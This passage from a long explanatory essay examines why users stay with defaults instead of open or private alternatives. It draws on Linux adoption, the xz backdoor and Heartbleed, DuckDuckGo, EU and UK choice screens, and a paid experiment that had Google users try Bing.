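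Programmers face fewer of these obstacles, since they know how to install an operating system and many of their tools run well on Linux. It's FOSS reports that 27.8% of respondents to the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, used Ubuntu for personal purposes. Respondents could name several systems, so this isn't a market share, but it is far above any figure found among the general public.

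The end of support for Windows 10 in October 2025 was a good test of whether ordinary users stay with Windows because they don't think about switching. Microsoft stopped providing free updates by default, and many older PCs didn't meet the official requirements for Windows 11. Like WhatsApp's notice in 2021, the deadline made people consider a choice they normally ignored. For some of them, the alternative to Linux was buying a new computer.

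Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 in October 2025, but Linux's share on StatCounter fell over the following winter. Windows 11 rose from just over half of Windows PCs in late 2025 to 72.78% about five months after the deadline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 continues gaining traction, nears 75% market share*. Microsoft had offered home users another year of security updates, so some may have switched to Linux later, when bots were distorting StatCounter's figures. But most people who responded to the deadline that winter stayed with Microsoft.

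### When the computer came with Linux

Installation was apparently not the only obstacle, since Linux also struggled on computers sold with it already installed. In 2007 and 2008, manufacturers sold netbooks, small laptops that often came with Linux because it was free and ran on weak hardware. *Mac climbs to record 7.95% share in Net Applications survey* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008) reported that Linux use rose by more than 16% in June 2008, from a small base. Microsoft responded by offering manufacturers cheap copies of Windows XP. A manager at MSI, one of the manufacturers, told Laptop Magazine that customers returned Linux netbooks at least four times as often as Windows ones. By early 2009, Microsoft was claiming 96% of US netbook sales.

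Valve's attempts to sell Linux to gamers help to separate preinstallation from missing applications:

| Product | Linux preinstalled? | Did it run the programs people wanted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netbooks, 2007–2009 | Often | Basic tasks, but not Windows programs | Windows soon replaced it |
| First Steam Machines, 2015 | Yes | Only a minority of Steam's games | Poor sales |
| Proton, 2018 | No | Many Windows games | Linux stayed near 1% on Steam |
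| Steam Deck, 2022 | Yes | Many Windows games | Sustained growth |

The Steam Deck is a handheld console from Valve that comes with SteamOS, Valve's Linux distribution, and Proton, Valve's software for running Windows games on Linux. Valve chose the Deck's components, so buyers didn't have to worry about drivers. Club386's *Steam hardware survey shows how Linux is slowly eating into Windows market* (2025) dates the sustained growth of Linux on Steam to the Deck's release in February 2022. The four products also differed in price and quality, and Proton improved over the years, but the pattern suggests that preinstallation works when the product also does what people bought it for.

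The Steam Deck also helped people who installed Linux themselves. In November 2025, 3.2% of Steam users were on Linux, and *Linux usage on Steam hits a record high* (Bonifield, 2025) reports that 26.4% of those used SteamOS. That leaves about 2.4% of all Steam users on other distributions, more than twice the total for Linux before the Deck. In March 2026, when Linux reached 5.33%, SteamOS again made up about a quarter. Valve had paid for the work on Proton to sell a console, and game developers had a reason to test their games on it. Anyone with another Linux computer could then play the same games, so choosing Linux became easier for people who would never buy a Deck.

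Android shows that Linux code can become widely used when it comes preinstalled. Android uses the Linux kernel and had 38.94% of the world market across all device types in December 2025, ahead of Windows at 29.99%, according to *Usage share of operating systems*. Google's ChromeOS, which also uses the kernel, reached nearly 11% of the desktop market in 2020, according to IDC figures in Statista's *Operating systems*. Schools bought many Chromebooks, the computers that run ChromeOS, because they were cheap and easy to manage.

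Android users gained little ability to inspect their phones. Google publishes much of Android's code, but most phones outside China also contain Google's closed apps and services, and the phone's maker adds its own drivers and programs. An expert who reads the published code still can't be sure what runs on a particular phone. Many makers also prevent owners from installing a modified version. The Linux kernel's licence requires makers to provide the kernel's source code, but doesn't require them to let owners run a changed copy on the phone. Since 2025 Google has developed Android in private and released the code afterwards, so outsiders can't follow most of the work as it happens. An open component can become extremely popular inside a product that its users still have to take on trust.

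### Munich's move to Linux and back

Governments are probably more attentive buyers than households, since they buy thousands of computers at once and employ specialists to compare them. In May 2003 Munich's city council decided to move about 14,000 computers to Linux from Windows NT, which Microsoft was going to stop supporting. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, had interrupted a skiing holiday to lobby the mayor. USA Today reported that Microsoft lowered its offer from $36.6 million to $23.7 million, but the city still chose a $35.7 million proposal from IBM and the Linux company SuSE. If the two offers covered comparable work, Munich was willing to pay about $860 more per computer to leave Microsoft.

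The city finished the project, called LiMux, in 2013, years later than planned, after moving nearly 15,000 computers to Linux. In 2012 the city estimated that LiMux cost about €23 million and that a comparable Windows system would have cost about €34 million. Hewlett-Packard's study for Microsoft put LiMux at about €61 million and Windows at about €17 million. The two sides disagreed about which costs to count and which version of Windows to use in the comparison, so neither comparison establishes whether the city saved money.

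In November 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, at a cost of about €50 million. Employees had complained about crashes and about documents that looked wrong after being exchanged with other offices. Some departments had kept Windows computers because their specialist programs needed Windows. The consultancy Accenture, which reviewed the city's IT in 2016, attributed much of the trouble to poor organisation, with responsibility spread over many departments.

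Politics mattered too. Dieter Reiter, who became mayor in 2014, was a critic of LiMux, and Microsoft moved its German headquarters into Munich in 2016, though nobody has shown that the move affected the vote. Given the politics, and because most of the staff used Linux for years, Munich is weak evidence that Linux can't work in a large office. It suggests more strongly that using different software from other organisations keeps causing problems after the switch, since every new specialist program and every document from another authority gave the city another reason to go back.

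### Schleswig-Holstein's slower migration

The northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein is making a similar change in a different order. In April 2024 its government decided to replace Microsoft's products on about 30,000 computers, starting with the office programs and leaving Windows until later. Employees can get used to LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, before the operating system changes, and the state has time to find the specialist programs that depend on Microsoft.

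In October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source software, after employees had complained of delays and failures. By December, LibreOffice had replaced Microsoft Office on nearly 80% of the computers outside the tax administration. The digital ministry expected to avoid more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million that year on the migration. At that rate, the savings would cover the spending in about seven months. However, the ministry is assessing its own project, and the licence savings don't account for the hours employees lose while learning new programs.

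### Transparency or independence

Officials in Munich and Schleswig-Holstein spoke mainly about independence from a supplier. Munich had to replace its system because Microsoft had decided to end support for it. Schleswig-Holstein's government calls its aim "digital sovereignty". Its concerns also included transparency, since it objected that it could not control how closed products handled its data or whether the data left the country.

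In January 2003, shortly before Munich's vote, Microsoft announced a programme that let national governments examine the source code of Windows. The programme wasn't intended for cities, but it shows how being able to inspect software differs from being independent of its supplier. A government that joined could look for hidden functions, yet only Microsoft could sell Windows, change it or decide when to stop supporting it. With Linux, a dissatisfied customer can hire another company to maintain the same code.

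The Munich and Schleswig-Holstein cases are therefore better evidence that buyers want a second supplier than that they want auditability. A published audit of a closed AI model would give such buyers little of what they wanted. Downloadable weights would give them more, because another company could run the model, even if nobody examined how the developer had trained it.

### Whether anyone reads the code

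Linux users depend on other people to inspect the code for them. The kernel has grown to nearly 42 million lines, according to Linux Magazine. A reviewer who read 1,000 lines every working day would need almost 170 years to finish, and a distribution contains thousands of other programs. Supporters of open source often quote the programmer Eric Raymond's saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which depends on somebody reading the code.

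Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a free program that much of the web used to encrypt its connections. One of OpenSSL's functions let a computer check that a connection was still working by sending a short message and asking the server to repeat it. The request stated the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check it. An attacker could send a four-letter word, describe it as 64,000 letters long, and receive the word followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key.

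The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL's public code for more than two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it in 2014. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular websites with encryption had been vulnerable. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Any company that relied on it could have paid for a review, but each could hope that another would. After Heartbleed, large technology companies began contributing millions of dollars to OpenSSL and similar projects.

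The xz backdoor of 2024 was deliberate. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, had for years maintained xz, a file-compression program that comes with most Linux distributions. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful code in 2021. Other accounts, which probably belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions. In February 2024, he or she released one that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's machines.

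The attacker hid the harmful code in files that looked like test data and that no person could read. The instructions that activated it were in the package that distributions downloaded, but not in the online repository where developers normally reviewed changes. Reading the public code would not have been enough to find the backdoor. Someone had to compare the package with the repository or work out what the test files did. Published AI model weights pose the same problem as the test files on a much larger scale, because nobody can read them either.

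Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident about five weeks after its release. He noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should and traced the delay to xz. The compromised versions had reached only test editions and a few fast-moving distributions, so most Linux systems were never at risk. Luck and access to the code both played a large part. Freund could investigate without the supplier's permission, and once he published his findings, other experts could confirm them and analyze the attack within days.

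Customers of the US software company SolarWinds had no such access when attackers put a backdoor into its closed network-management product. The company began distributing the compromised updates in March 2020, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor that December while investigating a break-in on its own network. Two attacks are too few to compare open and closed software in general, and Heartbleed, a bug in open code, went undetected for longer than either backdoor. Open code lets curious experts check it, but somebody still has to pay experts to review the dull parts.

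## DuckDuckGo and the screens that make people choose

Few products are as easy to replace as a search engine. The alternatives are free, and switching doesn't mean losing touch with friends or changing operating systems. DuckDuckGo, a US company founded in 2008, offers nearly the same service as Google and promises not to track its users. Most of its ordinary results come from Microsoft's Bing, and it earns money from ads matched to search terms instead of user profiles. In April 2026, StatCounter put its share of searches at about 0.7% worldwide and 1.74% in the United States.

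These shares could mean that most people prefer Google or that they have never thought about it. Switching takes a little effort. In its *Consultation* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, counted four to six steps to change the search engine in Google's Chrome browser, depending on the device. On an Android phone, the owner must change the search bar on the home screen separately. Anyone who cared a good deal about privacy would put up with that, but only if they thought of switching.

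### Does StatCounter undercount DuckDuckGo?

StatCounter counts the visits its client websites receive from each search engine. In a reply to the CMA, DuckDuckGo argues that this method is biased against it because privacy browsers and extensions block StatCounter's code. It also objects that StatCounter's sites carry less than 0.5% of internet traffic. It prefers Cloudflare Radar, which measures traffic through Cloudflare's network and so doesn't depend on code that a browser can block. DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in which measure the CMA chooses, since the CMA was asking how to rank search engines by popularity on a screen that millions of people would see.

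The objection is reasonable, but allowing for it still leaves DuckDuckGo with a small share of the market. If half of its American users blocked StatCounter's code and nobody else did, its true US share would be about 3.4%. For the true share to be 10%, about five in six of its users would have to block the code while no Google users did.

### The Microsoft exception

DuckDuckGo's privacy promise is a credence attribute, since users can't see what its servers record about a search. The promise also covers the company's browser, which blocks trackers, the pieces of code that let one company follow people across other companies' websites. In May 2022 the security researcher Zach Edwards tested the mobile version and found that it stopped trackers from Google and Facebook but let some of Microsoft's send data to Bing and LinkedIn.

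The chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, confirmed the exception and said DuckDuckGo's search contract with Microsoft required it. It applied to websites people visited in the browser, and he said searches on DuckDuckGo remained anonymous. The browser still blocked Microsoft's third-party cookies. In August 2022 the company announced it had renegotiated and would block Microsoft's tracking scripts too, apart from one that measures whether a click on a DuckDuckGo advertisement leads to a sale.

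Edwards could find the exception because a browser runs on the user's own device, where an expert can watch what it sends. Nobody outside the company can watch its search servers that way. Users therefore have to take the most private part of the service on trust, and the episode gave careful users some reason to trust the rest less. Under the rule from the first section, that lowers belief, which weakens the reason to switch. The episode probably doesn't explain DuckDuckGo's small share, since most Google users have never heard of it.

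### The rise in installs in May 2026

On 19 May 2026, Google redesigned its search box and made it easier to move from a search into a conversation with its AI. Google called this the box's biggest upgrade in more than 25 years, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*. DuckDuckGo's US installs rose after the redesign. Like WhatsApp's 2021 privacy notice, the change interrupted people's habits and led some to look for an alternative.

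A large percentage rise in installs can leave a search engine's share almost unchanged. The United States has roughly 300 million internet users. If DuckDuckGo normally gained 20,000 American users a day (an invented figure) and a surge raised that by half for a month, it would gain an extra 300,000 people, or 0.1% of the country's internet users, even if all of them stayed. Many probably would not, judging by Signal's downloads in January 2021.

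People's motives are uncertain too. DuckDuckGo lets people turn off AI features in its results, so someone who installed it to avoid AI answers may not have cared about tracking. (The company isn't opposed to AI and runs a private chat service called Duck.ai.) The rise is better evidence that people leave when a familiar product changes than that they already wanted more privacy.

### Three ways to take away Google's default

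Google has paid heavily to be the default search engine. It paid Apple alone $8–12 billion a year, according to the US Justice Department's complaint, quoted in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2023). Google would have little reason to pay so much if it expected everyone to choose it anyway.

The same paper explains why it matters whether people use Google out of preference or habit. If they prefer its results, a regulator that wants more competition should help rivals improve, for example by making Google share its search and click data. But better rivals won't help much if people use Google because it came with the phone, so the regulator would have to do something about the default. Governments have tried this in at least three ways, all on Android phones.

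In Russia, Google had to show all Android users a choice screen, a prompt that makes people pick a search engine instead of keeping the preset one. It listed Google, Yandex and Mail.ru. In the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Google introduced a similar screen in March 2020, but people saw it only while setting up a new Android device. Turkey used no choice screen, but its competition authority made Google change its contracts with phone makers so that they could negotiate with other companies over which search engine to preset.

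Decarolis and his co-authors estimated the effects by comparing the change in Google's share in each place with the change over the same period in countries that had done nothing. Subtracting the second change from the first removes anything that affected all the countries alike, such as an improvement in Google's results. In the version published in 2025, Google lost less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area and more than ten points in both Russia and Turkey. (The 2023 draft had put the losses at under 2, about 7 and about 12 points.)

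| Place | Who made the choice | Strongest rival | Fall in Google's mobile share (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area | Buyers of new Android devices, during setup | Varied by country, and not always on the list | Under 1 point |
| Russia | All Android users | Yandex | Over 10 points |
| Turkey | Phone makers | Yandex | Over 10 points |

Part of the difference comes from how many people saw a choice. In the 2023 draft, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that Google would have lost about 3 points in the European Economic Area if the screen had appeared on every Android device. If only a third of devices had shown it, a loss of 3 points among the people asked would be 1 point in the whole market. The published estimate for Europe is lower than the draft's, so the 3-point figure may also be too high.

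The rivals mattered at least as much. Yandex was already a household name in Russia, and its Russian results could compete with Google's. Most Europeans had no such alternative, and the screen didn't always include the strongest one available. Google at first auctioned places on the screen, and winners paid each time somebody picked them. This favoured the companies that earned the most from each user over those that most people wanted. A search engine that makes $10 from each user can outbid one that makes $5, even if ten times as many people would choose the second. DuckDuckGo lost its place in most countries in one auction in 2020, and said it had been priced out because it made less money from its users' data. Google made the places free in 2021. The draft estimates that always listing the most popular rival in each country would also have taken about 3 points from Google.

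Turkey's result has little to do with what users wanted. Yandex had the money and the motive to compete for the default position, and where a phone maker accepted, buyers got Yandex just as they had previously got Google. The shift of more than ten points there shows how strong defaults are. Neither Turkey's result nor Russia's shows a preference for privacy or openness, since Yandex is another advertising company that its users have to trust.

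Users in Europe chose from screens that often listed privacy-minded search engines, but Google lost almost no market share. KGI (2026), a technology-policy institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that choice screens had "failed on their own to alter market conditions in Europe", and described this as the research consensus.

### Firefox after the EU's browser mandate

A newer European law has had a more encouraging result for browsers. Since 7 March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to show a browser choice screen on iPhones and Android phones. One of the options is Firefox, made by the nonprofit-owned company Mozilla. Firefox's code is open, while Apple's Safari and Google's Chrome combine open and closed code.

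In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared Firefox's daily users in the 27 EU countries with those in 43 countries outside the EU, week by week from January 2022 to December 2025. As in the search study, they subtracted the change elsewhere from the change in the EU. Starting 15 months after the mandate, Firefox had 113% more daily users on iPhones and iPads than it would have had without the mandate, and 12% more on Android.

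These results depend on the assumption that, without the law, Firefox would have followed the same trend inside and outside the EU. The assumption is plausible because the trends were broadly similar before March 2024 and the break on Apple devices came immediately afterwards. The method can't separate the effect of the screen from the effects of other events in the EU at the same time, such as news coverage of the law.

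Mozilla supplied the data, employs two of the seven authors, and had paid for earlier research by four of the others. It wants regulators to require more of these screens, so its involvement is a reason for caution. The data do have an advantage over most evidence in this field, because they count copies of Firefox that people opened on a given day rather than downloads or survey answers.

Over the four years, Firefox averaged about 870,000 daily users on Apple devices and 3.9 million on Android across the EU, which has a population of some 450 million. Those averages include the growth after the mandate, so the figures before it were lower, perhaps 700,000 and 3.8 million. A 113% increase on 700,000 is roughly 800,000 people, and a 12% increase on 3.8 million is roughly 460,000. Because Firefox started from a much smaller base on Apple devices, its percentage increase there was about nine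 times as large as on Android, though it gained less than twice as many users. The conversion is rough because the study's estimate treats each country as one case, regardless of population.

### Why Apple's screen had more effect than Google's

The two companies carried out the same law differently. Apple showed its screen to existing iPhone owners when they first opened Safari after updating to iOS 17.4. They could put off the decision by tapping "Not Now". With iOS 18.2, Apple removed that option, required people to go through the full list, and showed the screen again to those whose default was still Safari. The chosen browser also took Safari's place in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen.

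Google showed its choice screen mostly on new or reset Android phones (its own Pixel phones were the main exception), and only where Chrome was the default browser. Chrome usually stayed at the bottom of the home screen even when the user had just chosen another browser.

The timing of the growth fits these differences. On Apple devices, Firefox's use was about 12% higher in the first month and 57% higher by the fourth. It then stayed fairly level until the tenth month, when Apple released iOS 18.2, and by the thirteenth month it was 98% higher. The second rise seems to come from asking people again, though the study doesn't isolate that effect. On Android, the study detected no effect at first, then a slow increase as people replaced their phones.

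Akesson and colleagues also estimate how much the Android screen affected the people who saw it. In an industry survey, 36% of smartphone users planned to buy a new phone within a year. If only that 36% saw the screen, an overall rise of 12% implies a rise of 12/0.36, or 33%, among them. Samsung's phones make up 51% of Android use in the EU, and some don't have Chrome as the default. If no Samsung phones showed the screen, the figure becomes 12/(0.36 × 0.49), or 68%. Both figures are probably too high, because the 12% applies from 15 months after the mandate. At the same rate of replacement, 45% of users would have new phones by then, which gives a range of 27% to 54%. Even so, most of the gap between Apple and Google probably comes from how many people each company asked to choose.

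### How a doubling can be a tiny loss for the leader

Firefox's growth and Google's loss of less than a point in search sound like opposite findings. They come from different markets, but they are also different kinds of number. A percentage rise compares a product with its own earlier size, and a percentage point is a hundredth of the whole market. In this invented market of 100 million phones, every new user of the small browser comes from the leader:

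| Browser | Before | After | Change in its own users | Change in market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small browser | 0.7 million | 1.5 million | +113% | +0.8 points |
| Leader | 90.0 million | 89.2 million | −0.9% | −0.8 points |
| All others | 9.3 million | 9.3 million | 0 | 0 |

The small company has more than doubled its users, but that growth would barely affect the market leader. Similarly, DuckDuckGo would double its worldwide share if it took 0.7 percentage points from Google.

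A small company that earns its money from users' searches can fund a better product if those searches double. But the leader's loss is a better measure of whether customers will push a whole industry towards openness, and that loss is very small. The Firefox study also can't show whether Safari lost users to more open products overall, because Mozilla's data cover only Firefox. DuckDuckGo says that Apple's screens boosted Chrome as well. Since Google pays to be the default search engine in Firefox, many people who left Safari for Firefox will have kept searching with Google.

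### The UK's plan to ask every year

Google handles more than 90% of searches in Britain. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to show people a search choice screen they can't skip when they first use an Android phone or Chrome, and again on a fixed date each year. Devices set up in the previous six months could be exempt from the yearly screen. The requirement would include Chrome on desktop computers and iPhones, where British users currently see no such screen. People could also try a search engine for a short time before deciding.

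Britain has had a voluntary choice screen on new Android phones since 2020. The CMA found that about 20% of the Android devices in use showed it in an average year, and that in every month a large majority of the people who saw it picked Google. This is better evidence of a preference for Google than its market share, because these users had to choose. But the CMA also found that people knew little about other search engines, and that some confused search engines with browsers. Somebody who wants to finish setting up a new phone may tap the one name they recognise without considering the others.

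The CMA cites a switching rate of "around 1%" from choice screens, which comes from past research and is not its own forecast for the plan. The figure is based on European results from Decarolis and his co-authors, which the CMA reports as a fall of 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points in Google's share, and on an experiment in which 1.1% of users moved to Bing when asked to make an active choice.

By the CMA's calculation, even a rate this low would justify the cost. It assumes that the new screen takes 25 seconds of a person's time, worth about 14p at £20.19 an hour. Extending the screen to Chrome on desktops and iPhones would cost Google and users up to £25 million over five years. The CMA values a better-matched search engine at £149.10 a year for each person who switches, so 30,000 to 50,000 extra switches a year would cover the cost. The screen would appear on 15 to 35 million more devices,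 and a switch on 1% of them would mean 150,000 to 350,000 switches.

The £149.10 figure is the weak part of the calculation because it comes from people in the same experiment who already used Microsoft's browser and preferred Bing. The CMA concedes that people who switch because of a choice screen probably have weaker preferences. If the benefit were a tenth as large, about £15, the plan would need 300,000 to 500,000 extra switches to cover its cost, which a 1% rate might not produce. The CMA also expects Google to improve its service once it has to compete for users every year, which would benefit people who never switch. Nobody has measured this benefit well, but the CMA estimates that an improvement worth 15p to 25p a year to each British user would cover the plan's cost.

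### DuckDuckGo's reply

DuckDuckGo calls the 1% "a floor" because earlier screens reached few people and left the other obstacles in place. It reports that, in countries where its brand is about as well known as in Britain, the search screen the EU required in 2024 raised the share of people who chose DuckDuckGo by about 40% compared with Google's older screen. If 1% had chosen it before, that increase would bring the share to 1.4%.

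DuckDuckGo's evidence on repeated screens is more useful to the CMA. When Apple showed its browser screen a second time, eight or nine months after the first, DuckDuckGo gained about as many installs as before. If each yearly screen moved 1% of the remaining Google users and none of them went back, Google would lose nearly 5% of its users in five years. That assumes each screen persuades new people, but there may eventually be no one left who is open to persuasion. Google warned the CMA that repeated screens would tire users. In DuckDuckGo's own survey, however, 69% of people wanted to see the screen again after one showing and 71% after two. The survey also found that few people remembered having seen the screen, even when prompted, so the decision evidently made little impression on them.

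These are the company's own figures, and its forecasts have been optimistic. According to the CMA, DuckDuckGo published research in 2020 suggesting that a well-designed menu could cut Google's mobile share by about 20%. The published estimate of the effect of Europe's first screen was less than one percentage point. DuckDuckGo would answer that Europe's screen was badly designed, and the Russian result gives that some support, although Russia also had Yandex.

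Much of the reply concerns the order of the list. The existing British screen shows the five most popular search engines first, in random order, and then up to seven others. DuckDuckGo wants all twelve in random order, with Google never at the top. Google is always among the first five now, but would be there 42% of the time if the list of twelve were fully random. DuckDuckGo cites research by the European consumer group BEUC in which more people picked a rival when Google appeared further down. Position shouldn't matter to someone with a firm preference, so this finding weakens the case that people who pick Google really want it, and also means that some people who pick DuckDuckGo have no particular preference for it.

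### AI assistants on the list

No AI assistant appears on Google's current British screens. In September 2026 the CMA revised its plan so that assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity could qualify, because people increasingly use them to search. The assistants would have to meet technical and security requirements, and every service on the screen would have to credit publishers' work fairly (CMA, 2026). The screen would have up to twelve places, and the test-drive would last at least a week. The yearly step also seems less demanding than in the earlier plan. The CMA describes it as a prompt to choose a default, and Rijo calls it a small reminder.

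Four organisations, including the owner of the Guardian, had argued against admitting AI services. They thought it inconsistent to count rival assistants as search engines when the CMA had left Google's own Gemini assistant out of its decision to regulate Google's search business. Others doubted that an assistant could handle searches by people who want to reach a particular website. DuckDuckGo cites a CMA survey in which only 13% of people mostly used AI for that purpose, and 7% for finding a product to buy. OpenAI replied that Google's search already runs on AI models and has an AI interface. Google's overhaul in May strengthened that argument, and the CMA largely accepted it.

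Google still opposes the change, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026), while DuckDuckGo worries that the method for allocating places could favour large AI apps. DuckDuckGo had warned earlier that counting installs from Google's app store would favour these apps, since people install chatbots for many purposes besides search. A method meant to open the market to small rivals could then give the best places to very large companies.

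The four eligibility tests in the January plan covered whether a service searches the whole web, works where people expect a search engine, and is considered a search engine by its users and by its maker. None required anyone to have checked the service's privacy claims. A private assistant could therefore win a place beside ChatGPT, but the screen would give people no independent reason to believe it was private.

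The CMA said in September that it expected to decide by the end of 2026. Wraight (2026) reported in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* that the CMA was still analysing the responses on 5 November.

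## The experiment that paid Google users to try Bing

Most people who see a search choice screen pick Google. They may have compared it with its rivals and liked it better, or they may never have used anything else. In 2024 a group of economists separated these explanations by paying Google users in the United States to try Microsoft's Bing and recording what they did afterwards. The experiment also measured how many people stay with a default because they never think about it, a problem economists had studied for decades, most famously in pensions.

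### Defaults in pensions and electricity

In April 1998 a large US health-care and insurance company began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan. Until then, employees had to fill in a form or phone to join. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after, when both groups had been in the job for 3 to 15 months. Among those who had to sign up, 37% were saving in the plan, compared with 86% of those enrolled automatically, who could leave at any time.

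The default also influenced how much people saved. The company set automatic contributions at 3% of pay, and 76% of the savers hired after the change were still at that rate, compared with about 10% of other savers. Some of them would have saved more if they had been required to choose their own rate. The average contribution among savers fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%, so saving across all employees rose only from about 2.7% of pay (0.37 × 7.4) to 3.8% (0.86 × 4.4). Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as the company's advice.

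The long-run gain is even smaller. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms and estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by 0.6% of income. Employees who had to enrol themselves gradually caught up. Many people also took their savings out when they changed jobs, so a default can lose much of its effect once something makes people decide again.

Green electricity is a closer match for auditable AI than savings are, because savers can see their balance but electricity customers can't tell from the socket how a supplier generated their power. In 2015 Felix Ebeling and Sebastian Lotz published an experiment with about 42,000 German households on an electricity supplier's website. About 7% of customers chose green power when they had to tick a box to get it, and about 69% did when the box was already ticked, even though green power cost slightly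 more.

People will evidently accept a quality they can't check, and pay a little for it, if it comes as the default. But green electricity works just as well as any other kind, while people who get a weaker AI model by default might notice that it's worse.

### How far to trust research on nudges

These cases are striking, and less striking ones may never have been published. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. When people had two options, making one the default raised the share who took it by about 27 percentage points on average. The effects varied widely. Ten of the 58 were indistinguishable from zero, and in two others people chose the default option less often. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones, which makes the German result unusually large for an environmental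 choice.

A default is one type of nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves people free to choose any of them. Research on nudges in general has been heavily criticised. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a large collection of nudge studies and corrected for journals' tendency to publish successes. The average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also rejected the original analysis's optimistic reading.

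Jachimowicz and colleagues had looked for publication bias in studies of defaults alone and found that, if anything, large effects were missing. This is somewhat reassuring, though their tests were less demanding than the later method. Publication bias also can't explain away the gap between 37% and 86% at a company with thousands of employees. But it can explain why the best-known examples are so dramatic, and it makes the average a poor guide to any particular market. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, the effect of a nudge depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours. Estimating the effect of a default search engine therefore requires an experiment with search engines.

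### How the experiment worked

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit Americans who browsed with Chrome or Microsoft Edge on a desktop or laptop computer. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The results cover the 1,461 who met the study's conditions, such as having one main search engine, and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them were Google users, whom the researchers randomly divided into groups.

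| Group of Google users | People | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Explained how to change bookmarks | No change |
| Active choice | 149 | Asked which search engine they wanted and showed them how to set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Switch bonus | 895 | Offered $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
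| Default change | 136 | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and 46% of those still used Bing after two months |

Two smaller groups received the same 14-day offer for $1 or $25.

The result for active choice is based on very few people, since 1.2% of 149 is about two. If the true rate were 4%, a group of this size would still have two or fewer switchers about 6% of the time. But the low figure is consistent with Europe, where the first choice screen had little effect on Google's market share. Most Google users choose Google when asked, even when given instructions for switching.

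Many Google users don't feel strongly about which search engine they use, though some wouldn't switch even for $25. An offer of $1 to use Bing for two weeks gave Bing 31% of the searches in that group. At $10 Bing's share was 64% (among people whose results the researchers had not altered), and at $25 it was 74%.

### What two weeks with Bing taught people

After the 14 days, the researchers stopped paying and asked people in the bonus group which search engine they wanted. Of those who had switched, 33% kept Bing. Comparing them with the 1.2% in the active-choice group would be misleading, because people who accepted $10 to use Bing probably disliked it less to begin with. A fairer comparison includes everyone who turned the money down. In the last week of the study, Bing had 22% of searches among everyone offered a bonus and 2.5% among those who had only made a choice. Both groups had chosen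 freely, so the difference of almost 20 points comes from having tried Bing.

Of the people who kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give more than one reason). Google users also compared the overall quality of the two search engines on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to +2 (Bing is a lot better). Their average rating started at −1.43 and rose by about half a point, so they still thought Google was better.

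For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on every page, so that the least relevant links came first. After two weeks, these people rated the relevance of Bing's links only slightly lower than they had before trying it, so they had expected the real Bing to be nearly as bad as the reversed version. Yet reversing the results reduced Bing's later market share by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, though the data don't rule out a loss of up to 9 points.

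Bing's average rating for privacy, compared with Google's, also rose from −0.61 to −0.14, although two weeks of searching couldn't show participants what Microsoft does with its records. The likeliest explanation is that people who came to like Bing trusted it more in general. Participants who got scrambled results gained less confidence in Bing's privacy, which supports this explanation, but the difference is only borderline statistically significant. Trying a product seems to raise people's trust in qualities they can't verify by using it.

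### Forgetting to switch back

The default-change group had agreed to use Bing for only two days. After that, nobody paid them to continue or reminded them to choose a search engine. Among those who had accepted, Bing's share of searches was 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Of the people still using Bing who were asked why, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort.

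People don't always know why they do things, but the experiment offers a way to check these answers. About four weeks in, Bing had 40% of searches in the whole default-change group and 22% in the bonus group, whose members had been asked to choose again. If people learn about as much from two days with Bing as from two weeks, the extra 18 points come from people who would have returned to Google if asked. That is 45% of the default-change group's Bing use (18/40), close to the 42% who said they forgot or didn't bother. Google has inattentive users too, but most of them would choose Google anyway.

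### Three barriers in one equation

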